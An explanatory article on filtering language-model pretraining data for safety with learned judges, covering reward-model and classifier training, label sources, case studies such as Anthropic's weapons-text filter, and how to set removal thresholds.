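# Using learned reward models to filter pre-training data for safety

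## What does it mean to filter training data with a learned judge?

Filtering training data means screening text before a language model learns from it. A language model is a program that learns to continue text. It learns from trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), most of them copied from the public web, which includes abuse, private addresses and instructions for crimes. No staff could check that much text by hand, so developers use a second trained model, called a *learned judge*, to score each document. The score determines whether the document is kept, removed or changed before training.

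### What a model keeps from pretraining

Developers build a language model in stages. The first and longest is *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a large body of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *Fine-tuning* comes later and trains the model for less time on a smaller, more targeted set of examples.

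Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows what pretraining and fine-tuning each contribute by comparing how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has only been pretrained, names George W. Bush and then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training the same base model further, names Bush, gives his years in office and stops. The model had already learned the fact in pretraining, and fine-tuning changed how it presented the answer.

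The same goes for facts that a developer would rather the model didn't know. Fine-tuning can teach a model to refuse questions about nerve agents, but the chemistry stays in its parameters, and more fine-tuning can undo the refusal. Researchers have therefore tried to delete knowledge after training, which is called *machine unlearning*. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) points out that the only exact method is to retrain from scratch without the unwanted data, which is too expensive for a large model. All other methods are approximations. Goel and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of models after unlearning, and it could still identify inputs from the supposedly forgotten data after every major unlearning algorithm they tried. This doesn't show that the models could recite the data, but the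 remaining traces were associated with greater vulnerability to attacks that reconstruct it.

A more practical measure of unlearning is how long it withstands someone determined to reverse it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best methods withstand several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one update of the model's parameters. Running that many steps takes little work, which matters most for an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download and train further. This weakness is the main argument for keeping the text out of the training data.

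However, a clean pretraining corpus does not by itself determine what the finished model can do. Lambert rejects the popular view that a model learns nearly everything in pretraining and picks up only style afterwards. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU hours for reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its R1 model, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining the model underneath, and Lambert expects the later stages to keep growing.

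### Classifiers, reward models and prompted models

Most learned judges in use are *classifiers*. A developer collects examples, has people or another model label them harmful or harmless, and trains the classifier to estimate the probability that a new text is harmful. A classifier can be a tiny program, like the toxicity classifier that comes with the open corpus Dolma, which works from single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It can also be a language model. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes one that was fine-tuned at the AI company Anthropic to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

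A *reward model* learns from comparisons. People (or an AI standing in for them) look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and training adjusts the model until the gap between its two scores predicts the picks. In the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

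where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores. A lead of two points means an 88% chance of being preferred. Only the gap counts: add ten to every score and the predictions stay the same. So a reward of 1.3 means nothing by itself, and a developer who wants to use it as a filter has to look at scored texts to find out where the bad ones begin. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) keeps the phrase "learned judge" for reward models alone; the wider sense is more useful here, since so few filters are reward models.

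The remaining option is to *prompt* a general language model, without further training, to judge documents against a written definition of harm. This takes little setup, but it runs slowly. Chen and colleagues tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored highest on their test documents but was too expensive to run over a whole pretraining corpus, so they used the small fine-tuned classifier instead.

Classifiers predominate, as the surveys show. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists two learned scorers for undesirable content, one for toxicity and one for sensitive personal information, and both are classifiers. Reward models proper mostly filter answers written by other models, where there is a prompt and rival answers to compare. The distinction matters less for a safety decision than it might seem. Both kinds of judge produce a score that approximates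 somebody's judgements about a limited set of examples, and both are then run on billions of documents that may look quite unlike those examples. Somebody still has to choose the score at which text is removed.

Learned judges grew out of much cruder filters, such as lists of blocked words. Google's C4 corpus dropped every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), the list was originally made to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. Word lists ignore context. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) collects sentences that contain commonly blocked words, including a plain one about using violence and intimidation to force a political ultimatum. Toxicity classifiers, trained on text that people had rated, were the next step. In 2022 OpenAI's InstructGPT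 set the standard recipe for fine-tuning with a reward model, and in 2023 Korbak and colleagues brought human preferences into pretraining. Developers then began prompting language models to judge pages, at first mainly to pick out well-written or useful ones. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports that most pretraining still relies on simple filters that block particular web addresses or explicit profanity.

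### One document on its way through

Suppose a crawler has copied a page from an online microbiology course that includes a passage on how laboratories grow a dangerous bacterium. Other programs have stripped out the menus and discarded duplicates. Some pipelines then run a test that takes little compute to decide which documents need a classifier that takes more. In *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a document goes to the classifier only if it contains at least two terms from a keyword list. About nine in ten documents don't, and are kept without further checks. The course page contains many of these terms, so it goes to the classifier.

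Suppose the classifier gives the course page a score of 0.95. The developer has set a *threshold*, the score at which texts start being flagged instead of kept. Chen and colleagues chose 0.939. With that threshold, the course page is flagged and a page that scores 0.93 is kept, though the two pages may hardly differ.

A developer can handle a flagged page in several ways. The simplest is to drop the whole page, including the lecture notes. In *token filtering*, the developer ignores only the flagged tokens during training and keeps the rest. In *conditional training*, the page stays in the data with a control token that marks it as unsafe, so that the model can be steered away from similar text when it is used. Another language model can also rewrite the page. Sam and colleagues describe a method that keeps the useful facts and adds an explanation of why acting on them would be dangerous.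 All of these methods run automatically, and in nearly every case no person looks at the page.

### Where in training a judge can act

The web corpus is the obvious dataset to filter, but it is also the largest, which limits how much compute a developer can use on each document. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes running automated filters over the pretraining corpus to remove sexual content and personal information. It describes this filtering separately from the model's later safety training.

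Near the end of pretraining, many developers switch to a smaller, curated mixture with extra instructional and specialist text. This stage is called *annealing* or *midtraining*. O'Brien and colleagues trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion in the annealing stage, and for one of their models they used a different filter in each stage. The annealing stage is worth examining separately because specialist text is likely to contain dangerous technical detail.

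A reward model can also filter fine-tuning data. Much of this data now comes from other models, often by *distillation*, in which a student model trains on the outputs of a stronger teacher. In *best-of-n sampling*, a developer draws n answers to each prompt from a model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Doing this for many prompts produces a training set in which the reward model has chosen every answer.

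A training-data filter differs from a *guardrail*, which blocks harmful requests or answers while a finished product is in use. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) notes that similar classifiers can do both jobs, and that a developer might run a small one such as LlamaGuard 1B on the live product and a slower, stronger one such as ShieldGemma 27B on training data, where nobody is waiting for a reply. A guardrail leaves the knowledge inside the model, and anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can switch the guardrail off. Users can't switch off a training filter, but developers can't easily correct one either. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) warns that developers may discover a bad filter only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to train the model again from scratch.

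In practice, guardrails and training filters also detect different things. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four well-known training filters (two word lists and two classifiers) and three guardrails on sentences from the web. Of the 257,210 sentences that none of the filters flagged, each guardrail marked between 3,921 and 10,800 as unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard mostly flagged breaches of intellectual property and privacy, which none of the four filters was built to detect. Passing a filter therefore shows only that a text lacked what that filter is designed to find.

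### Counting a judge's mistakes

A judge can miss a harmful text or flag a harmless one. Three rates describe how often it makes these errors, and they are easiest to see in a table of counts. This example uses invented numbers for a corpus of one million documents, of which 1,000 are truly harmful.

| | Flagged | Kept | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
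| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

*Recall* is the share of harmful texts that the judge flags (900 of 1,000, or 90%). The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless texts it flags (9,990 of 999,000, or 1%). *Precision* is the share of flagged texts that are harmful (900 of 10,890, or about 8%).

The judge in this example catches nine in ten harmful documents and wrongly flags one in a hundred harmless ones, but eleven of every twelve documents it flags are harmless because harmful text is so rare. On a test set with 1,000 documents of each kind, the same judge would flag 900 harmful documents and 10 harmless ones, for a precision of 99%. Precision on a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to precision on the web.

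Low precision may be tolerable. The judge in the table discards about 1% of the corpus, and a developer with text to spare can replace the lost text. But the wrongly flagged documents tend to come from harmless subjects close to the target. Chen and colleagues found that an over-strict weapons filter did the most harm to ordinary chemistry and biology. The importance of the 100 harmful documents the judge missed depends on how many examples a model needs to learn what they teach. *Open Technical Problems* leaves open whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need more extensive filtering.

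### Less dangerous knowledge, or better behaviour

Developers filter training data for two purposes. One is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model so that it cannot help someone make a weapon. The other is to change how the model behaves, for example by making it less abusive or less inclined to deceive. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) similarly distinguishes filtering for dangerous capabilities from filtering for misalignment, which might target stories about AI systems that turn against people.

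Removing dangerous knowledge and removing toxic language require different judges. A knowledge filter should catch a polite, well-edited laboratory protocol for growing a pathogen, but a toxicity classifier would pass it. The reverse is true of a stream of insults on a gaming forum. Anyone who reports that "filtering works" has to say which kind of filtering they mean.

So far, there is better evidence for filtering out knowledge than for filtering out behaviours. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues judge that filtering limits harmful capabilities more effectively when it targets a broad domain of knowledge than when it targets narrower behaviours. *Open Technical Problems* similarly concludes that filtering out whole fields of science or engineering can build lasting safeguards, while filtering for simpler tendencies such as toxicity does not. These reviews are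 less independent than they look, because they rely on the same few experiments, notably *Deep Ignorance*, and Stephen Casper, one of that paper's lead authors, also helped to write the *International AI Safety Report*.

A plausible explanation is that a model never trained on the details of a technical procedure cannot easily work them out, whereas rudeness is easy to learn. Filtering out examples of bad behaviour may even backfire. Sam and colleagues cite work in which models trained on no harmful text understood harm less well and complied more readily with harmful requests. Computer security does not fit either pattern well, because attackers and defenders need largely the same knowledge, and no one has yet shown that a filter can separate what one needs from what the other needs.

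## How is the judge built, and where do its labels come from?

A learned judge learns what counts as harmful from labelled examples and from its *loss*, the quantity that training minimizes. The loss determines what a score means. A reward model and a safety classifier can have the same architecture and process the same texts, but the usual loss for a reward model doesn't give its scores the zero point that a filter needs.

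### Training on comparisons

A reward model is typically a language model with one extra layer, which turns its internal activations into a single number $r(x,y)$ for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard way to train one. When labellers pick a winner, $y_w$, over a loser, $y_l$, the Bradley–Terry model gives that pick a probability of $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. Training searches for the parameters that make all the recorded picks together as probable as possible. Their joint probability is a product with one factor per pick. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. Averaged over the dataset, the loss is

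$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

A pair with equal scores has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 when the winner leads by two points and rises to 2.13 when it trails by two. Wrongly ranked pairs also have more influence on the parameters. A pair whose winner trails by two has about seven times as much influence as one whose winner leads by two. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

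Now take a second reward model whose score is $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$, where $f$ can be any function of the prompt. The gap between two answers to the same prompt is

$$r'(x,y_w)-r'(x,y_l) = r(x,y_w)+f(x)-r(x,y_l)-f(x) = r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l).$$

The extra term cancels, so both models have the same loss on every pair, and no amount of comparison data can distinguish them. Rafailov and colleagues call this a well-known under-specification of Bradley–Terry and related models.

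The shift can differ from prompt to prompt, which is worse for a filter than a single unknown constant. In an invented example, a reward model scores a good cake recipe 1 and a mediocre one −1, and scores sound pesticide advice 4 and dangerous pesticide advice 2. A threshold at zero removes the mediocre recipe and keeps the dangerous advice. If both pesticide scores were five points lower, the same threshold would remove the sound advice as well. Both sets of scores fit the comparisons equally well. Some developers shift the scores to average zero for each prompt, but zero then represents an average answer to that prompt, and the average answer to a request for nerve agent recipes may be dangerous.

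A web page has no prompt. A developer could score every page as an answer to an empty prompt, which would give all pages the same shift. But the labellers compared only chat answers, never web pages, so the loss did not train the model to rank web pages. The scores might still be useful, since models often generalise beyond their training examples, but a developer would have to confirm that with labelled pages.

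*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends adding a calibration layer to convert reward scores into probabilities for uses such as safety gating. However, a single conversion curve for all texts cannot correct a shift in scores that varies by topic. Fitting the curve also requires examples labelled safe or unsafe, and with enough of these examples a developer could train a judge on them directly.

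### Scoring one text at a time

Training on such labels is called *pointwise*, because each text counts by itself and needs no rival. If $s$ is the judge's score and $y$ is 1 for an unsafe text and 0 for a safe one, the usual loss is

$$\ell = -\,y\log\sigma(s) - (1-y)\log\big(1-\sigma(s)\big).$$

Here, adding the same number to every score does change the loss. For example, a safe text with a score of −2 has a loss of 0.13, and adding three to every score raises that loss to 1.31. Training therefore fixes zero as the score at which the judge gives a 50% probability that the text is unsafe.

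DeepSeek used both pairwise and pointwise training for R1's reward models (*DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI, 2025). The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of answers. An earlier DeepSeek model judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and the company kept only pairs with a clear difference in average score. The safety model learned pointwise from 106,000 prompts with model-written responses, each labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary of a response, while the safety model also read the reasoning.

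Pointwise labels suit safety because a pairwise comparison always favors one answer, even when both are dangerous. DeepSeek used the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, not to filter a corpus. But a pointwise safety reward model is effectively a classifier, so it could supply the scores a filter needs.

Even then, the judge's probability is accurate only for a mix of texts like its training set. Suppose half of the training examples were unsafe, but only one web page in a thousand is. If nothing else differs, a page that the judge scores at 50% has about a 0.1% chance of being unsafe.

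### From chat answers to web pages

Most safety judges were built for short texts, such as comments or chatbot answers. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, describes what goes wrong when developers run these judges on web pages.

Some documents are too long for a judge to score well in one pass. Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer, works best on a sentence or two, so to test it on whole pages, Mendu and colleagues cut each page into 500-character pieces and took the highest score. The classifier in *Deep Ignorance* reads up to 8,192 tokens at a time, and O'Brien and colleagues flagged a document if any piece of it crossed the threshold. This approach catches a dangerous paragraph inside a long harmless report, but it also makes long documents more likely to be flagged by mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces and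 its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 18% of harmless documents with twenty pieces.

The many pages that describe harm without endorsing it pose a harder problem. A medical article on suicide prevention uses much the same vocabulary as a forum post that encourages suicide. Mendu and colleagues therefore replaced the usual two labels with three. *Safe* pages have nothing to do with the harm, *Topical* pages discuss it neutrally or critically, and *Toxic* pages promote it or explain how to do it. Each page gets one label for each of five kinds of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm such as health disinformation, sexual content, illegal activity, and self-harm. In the web corpora they examined, 2.1% to 4.1% of the content was Toxic and 3.4% to 10.6% was Topical, so a filter that cannot separate Topical from Toxic pages could easily discard more useful text than harmful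 text.

Mendu and colleagues' best judge was GPT-4o with a long written prompt. They compared judges by *F1*, defined as $2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only if precision $P$ and recall $R$ are both high. On pages labelled by experts, the prompted GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.83 for Toxic content, against 0.63 for Perspective API, which missed about half of the Toxic pages. GPT-4o found only 57% of the Toxic pages for ideological harm and 61% for hate and violence. They trace the errors on hate and violence to what they call reporting pages, such as a news story that quotes a hateful speech without approving of it.

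The prompt did not work as well with other models. Google's Gemma 2 27B had an F1 of 0.35 with it. Developers therefore need to retest a written definition of harm whenever they change the model that applies it.

### Who supplies the labels

The oldest source of labels is ordinary people, and a judge trained on their labels also picks up their prejudices. For example, the toxicity classifier that comes with the Dolma corpus was trained on Jigsaw's collection of online comments, which human raters had marked for toxicity. Stranisci and colleagues list this classifier among the filters they audited.

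People are too slow to label much of a pretraining corpus, so developers increasingly use human labels to check a judge rather than train it. For the open model Apertus, volunteers labelled a sample of the fine-tuning data. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) explains that the developers tested several classifiers against those labels, chose one based on Qwen3-32B, and used it to label the rest of the data.

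Another way to save human effort is to have people label only the examples that classifiers are unsure about. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) trained three classifiers on a tenth of an existing dataset of prompts, ran them on the rest, and sent people only the prompts with an average predicted probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. *ExpGuard* (2026) did nearly the opposite. It had three commercial language models each write out their reasoning and assign a category, then dropped the 4.8% of specialised examples that had no clear consensus. This makes the labels cleaner but removes the cases a judge most needs in training, and a test set without them will make the judge look better than it is.

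Experts supply better labels, but fewer of them. Mendu and colleagues had two in-house specialists, each with more than five years' experience, label 491 web pages independently. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is good for a subject so hard to define, but the specialists still disagreed about some pages despite using the same guidelines. They then discussed those pages and refined the guidelines.

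Experts can also write rules for a language model to apply. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's version, which the company developed for guardrails and later adapted for filtering. The policy, or *constitution*, lists both restricted and permitted content. For chemical weapons, the restricted list includes purifying controlled chemicals, and the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry. A language model without refusal training writes questions covering both lists, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Translating and paraphrasing the results adds variety. Nobody has to label the text separately, because the developers know which kind they asked for, but the label will be wrong if the model misunderstands an instruction.

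The list of permitted content matters as much as the list of restricted content. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes another classifier built this way, lists journalism, historical discussion and support for victims as permitted contexts. Its developers used the policy to generate harmless examples that share topics and vocabulary with harmful ones but differ in intent. This is a sensible way to handle text that reports on harm, at least in the short prompts that HaloGuard reads.

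Labels for a reward model's training pairs can also come from a written policy. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (Li, Gao et al., 2025) starts with 400 safety rules written by GPT-4 and keeps the 100 that overlap least. For each pair of answers, the method selects five relevant rules on which the answers differ most, scores both answers from 0 to 1 on each rule, and labels the answer with the higher average as preferred. The resulting reward model ranked first for safety on RewardBench, a standard test, in January 2025. However, the method keeps only the preference for training and discards the absolute scores, which would be useful for filtering.

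O'Brien and colleagues combined several of these sources to train their biology classifier. They wanted to find *proxy* knowledge, meaning dual-use biology that tends to accompany knowledge of biological weapons but is not itself a recipe for one. Experts had already assembled a collection of scientific papers with and without such knowledge. A classifier trained only on papers might fail on a lecture transcript or a news story, so O'Brien and colleagues had a small language model rewrite documents as lectures, exams and articles. They also had a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, label about 75,000 web pages that their keyword list had picked out. The training set looked like this:

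| Source of the documents | Proxy knowledge | Other | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Expert-made collection | 15,231 | 59,041 | 74,272 |
| Rewrites by a language model | 45,801 | 18,575 | 64,376 |
| Web pages labelled by Llama 3.3 70B | 6,485 | 53,051 | 59,536 |
| Total | 67,517 | 130,667 | 198,184 |

Experts directly chose fewer than a quarter of the positive examples, and two thirds of the positives are rewrites. On the expert-made collection, the keyword list had a precision of 58% and a recall of 98%. Adding Llama's web pages to the test lowered precision to 44% and left recall unchanged.

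### Copying an expensive judge

Llama 3.3 70B could in principle have labelled the entire corpus, but that would have taken an enormous amount of compute. The usual solution is distillation, in which a strong model labels a sample and a much smaller model learns to reproduce its labels. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their full pipeline would add 0.83% to the compute for training the language model. About two thirds of that extra compute went into producing the labels and rewritten documents, and running the finished filter over all the data took less than half as much.

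Mendu and colleagues distilled their GPT-4o judge into HarmFormer, a model with 149 million parameters. GPT-4o labelled three million web pages, and HarmFormer learned from a balanced selection of about 250,000 of them. Doubling HarmFormer's maximum input from 512 to 1,024 tokens raised its F1 from 0.83 to 0.85. These scores measure agreement with GPT-4o, which itself agreed only imperfectly with the experts. HarmFormer also inherited GPT-4o's weakness on reporting pages, which made up most of its false positives. It found only 44% of the pages that GPT-4o had labelled Toxic for hate or violence.

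A student model's ability to overcome its teacher's errors seems to depend on whether it labels single tokens or whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford tried to keep medical knowledge out of models as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled 128,000 documents, and a classifier built on a 224-million-parameter model learned to match it with an F1 of 0.94 on web text. The original token labels came from sparse autoencoders, a tool for reading a model's activations. Rathi and Radford also tested a deliberately poor 13-million-parameter teacher. The larger model became better than this teacher when it learned to label tokens, but was consistently worse when it learned to label documents.

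Rathi and Radford tested how label quality affects the finished filter by randomly flipping some of their token classifier's labels and training language models on the resulting data. A small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective, but further errors made less difference once the rate was already high. Random flips probably understate the harm from real labeling errors, which can be systematic. For example, a teacher that mislabels every news report about terrorism repeats the same mistake throughout the corpus, so its errors are concentrated on one subject.

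A harm classifier can give its top score mostly to benign pages when it runs on ordinary web text. For *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) scored about 500 million documents with the Safety Pretraining project's classifier, which rates harm from 0 to 5. They then had Claude Opus 4.6 rate 975 of the pages that had received a 5. Claude gave 2.7% of them a 5 and rated 61% as benign (0 or 1). Typical mistakes were domain-registration records, spam written for search engines, chemical safety data sheets and source code. These are common on the web, but few people would think to include them in a test set for a harm classifier. The audit used another model as the reference and checked only flagged pages, so it doesn't measure how much harmful text the classifier missed.

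Developers can also miss a judge's mistakes if they use it to select both training and test data. *DETER* (2026), which combines filtering with training that suppresses medical knowledge, points out that its classifier selected the training data and defined some of the test data. Any kind of medical text the classifier overlooks would then stay in training and be missing from the medical part of the test. The team added outside datasets and benchmarks to reduce this problem.

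### Anthropic's filter for weapons text

Chen and colleagues ran into most of these difficulties in a single study, which Anthropic published in August 2025. They wanted to remove weapons text from pretraining data without damaging the model's other abilities. They began by comparing six ways of scoring a document:

| Method | How it scores a document | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | A small language model learns from examples labelled harmful or harmless | Moderate |
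| Prompted classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet checks the document against a written constitution | High |
| Holdout loss, fine-tuned | A model trained on harmful text competes with an ordinary one to predict the document | High |
| Holdout loss, prompted | As above, but the specialist only has harmful documents in its prompt | High |
| FastText | A tiny classifier looks at pairs of neighbouring words | Very low |
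| Named entities | A program measures how densely listed names occur | Lowest |

They also tried a second version of the prompted classifier, with a constitution that covered a different aspect of the weapons problem.

The holdout-loss methods need no verdict from a judge on whether a document is harmful. A language model's loss on a document measures how badly it predicts the text, token by token. A specialist that has studied weapons documents should predict another weapons document better than an ordinary model does. The score for a document $d$ is in essence the difference

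$$s(d) = L_{\text{ordinary}}(d) - L_{\text{specialist}}(d).$$

Suppose the ordinary model has an average loss of 2.9 per token on a page about enriching uranium, and the specialist has 2.3. The score is the difference, 0.6, and the page looks suspicious. A page of song lyrics might have a loss of 1.2 under both models, for a score of zero. The subtraction gives each document its own baseline, so scores can be compared across subjects, unlike Bradley–Terry scores. A likely weakness is that a model trained on weapons chemistry will also get better at predicting ordinary chemistry, which would raise the scores of harmless chemistry pages.

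The idea comes from Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), who used it to speed up training in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning*. For each example, they took the loss of the model in training, subtracted the loss of a small model trained on a separate *holdout* set, and trained on the examples with the largest differences. These are examples that the model has not yet learned but that the holdout data show are learnable. On a dataset of a million clothing images from the web, the method needed 18 times fewer steps than training on random examples and reached 2% higher accuracy. Chen and colleagues instead used weapons text as the holdout set and treated the examples with the largest differences as candidates for removal.

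The researchers had no labeled documents for comparing the methods, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. It wrote the harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. A version without refusal training wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons. The prompted classifier had the highest F1 on these documents, at 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned classifier at 0.94. The researchers left out the named-entity method because it targets only a subset of the harmful material.

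Chen and colleagues used the small classifier as the main filter because of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cost. They tested it alone, with the list of named entities, and in a two-step filter with the prompted classifier. For each filter, they pretrained models from scratch and compared them with models trained on unfiltered data. They drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool so that both models in a comparison saw the same number of examples.

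Adding the named entities brought no consistent benefit. Adding the prompted classifier, which had scored best on the test documents, made the filter worse. Models trained on the filtered data did slightly better on weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data. The difference could be noise, but the filter clearly failed to lower their scores as intended.

Chen and colleagues suggest two explanations for why a lead of 0.02 in F1 on synthetic text did not predict which filter would work. Real pretraining documents may differ too much from the synthetic ones used to rank the classifiers. The definition of harm may also be too subtle for a simple prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn it from labelled examples. The first explanation seems especially plausible because Claude 3.5 Sonnet both wrote the test documents and served as the prompted judge, and a tidy answer to an exam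 question looks little like a scanned report or a forum thread.

They chose the small classifier alone. At a threshold of 0.939, accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a margin of 0.4 points on each figure. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction, although the fall is only 2.9 percentage points. The explanation lies in guessing. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing scores 25%, and only the accuracy above that level counts as knowledge:

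$$\frac{30.8-25}{33.7-25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.67.$$

Filtering removed about 33% of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. Subtracting chance is reasonable, since even perfect filtering could not be expected to push the score below 25%. But it makes a small absolute change look large when the starting score is low. If each answer is either learned or a random guess, the unfiltered model had learned the answers to about 12% of the questions and the filtered model about 8%. The margins also matter more on this scale. If they are independent standard errors, the 33% reduction has a standard error of five or six percentage points.

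At the chosen threshold, Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in harmless abilities, including predicting prose and code, MMLU as a whole, its chemistry and biology questions, and mathematics, where results varied more between thresholds. They also read samples of the flagged documents and found the kind of weapons information they had meant to remove. This check can reveal false positives but not harmful documents that stayed in the corpus. Any that remain may partly explain why the filtered model still scores above chance on weapons questions. Ordinary science, which the filter was designed to keep, may also contribute because it helps with many of those questions.

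## Where should the cut be made?

Lowering a judge's threshold removes more harmful text but also more harmless text. The best threshold depends on how bad it is to keep harmful text relative to discarding harmless text. If developers can put a number on that ratio and the judge gives accurate probabilities, they can calculate the threshold.

### The rule for accurate probabilities

Suppose a judge gives a document a probability $p$ of being harmful. Let $C_{FP}$ be the cost of removing a harmless document (a false positive) and $C_{FN}$ the cost of keeping a harmful one (a false negative). Removing the document is a mistake with probability $1-p$, so the expected cost of removal is $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$. Keeping it is a mistake with probability $p$, so the expected cost of keeping it is $p\,C_{FN}$. Removal is the cheaper choice when

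$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} < p\,C_{FN} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}.$$

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general version of this rule. The threshold depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other. If they are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If keeping a harmful document is 50 times as bad as removing a harmless one, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%, and the developer should remove even a document that is 97% likely to be harmless.

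Elkan also warns that people often measure the two costs from different baselines. This is easy to do with a filter because removing a harmful document also discards any useful text in it. If losing any document, harmful or not, costs $v$ and keeping a harmful one costs $h$, then $C_{FP}$ is $v$, but $C_{FN}$ is only $h-v$, and the threshold is $v/h$. The correction is negligible for a page of weapons instructions, but it matters much more for a long, informative forum thread that contains one insult.

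### When the scores are not probabilities

The rule works only if the scores are *calibrated*, meaning that about a fifth of the documents scored 0.2 are harmful, and likewise for every other score. *To do or not to do* (2021) notes that ranking the texts correctly is not enough.

Elkan gives the example of naive Bayes classifiers, which treat each clue in a text as independent evidence and so produce scores too close to 0 or 1. Suppose such a classifier gives a score of 0.001 to a group of pages of which a tenth are harmful. With a threshold of 2%, the developer would keep them all, although under the rule they should be removed. The order of the scores is usually still right, so Elkan recommends finding the threshold by trial. In *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020), the procedure is to add up the penalties for all mistakes on a labelled validation set at each possible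 threshold, and choose the threshold with the lowest total. In *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010), the threshold with the lowest total penalty was consistently higher than the theoretical one. Once the penalty for a false alarm was more than 30 times that for a miss, this threshold was 1, which made the classifier useless.

One kind of miscalibration has an exact remedy. Elkan shows how to correct a judge's probabilities when harmful text is rarer in the corpus than in its training set. The correction is simplest in odds, $p/(1-p)$. If $b$ is the harmful share of the training examples and $b'$ the harmful share of the corpus, then

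$$\text{true odds} = \text{judge's odds} \times \frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}.$$

A judge trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts overestimates the odds of harm in a corpus where harmful documents are rare. If 0.5% of the documents are harmful, the true odds are the judge's odds divided by 199. A developer who wants to remove everything with a true probability of harm above 2% (odds of 1 to 49) should therefore set the threshold at odds of about 4 to 1, which is a score of 0.80. So a high threshold, like the 0.939 that Chen and colleagues chose, doesn't by itself show that a developer worries more about wrong removals than about misses.

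The correction assumes that the corpus differs from the training set only in how common harmful text is. It can't help when the judge rates a chemical safety data sheet as harmful because the training set had nothing like it.

### A million documents at two thresholds

Take a corpus of 1,000,000 documents, of which 5,000 are harmful, and one judge at two thresholds. The numbers are invented.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
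|---|---:|---:|
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 0.2% |
| Harmful documents flagged | 4,500 | 3,000 |
| Harmless documents flagged | 19,900 | 1,990 |
| Total flagged | 24,400 | 4,990 |
| Precision | 18% | 60% |
| Harmful documents left | 500 | 2,000 |

The high threshold is more precise, but it leaves four times as many harmful documents in the corpus as the low threshold, and even the low threshold removes less than 2.5% of the data. Lowering the threshold removes 1,500 more harmful documents and 17,910 more harmless ones, or about 12 harmless documents for each harmful one. The low threshold is therefore better if missing a harmful document is more than about 12 times as bad as removing a harmless one.

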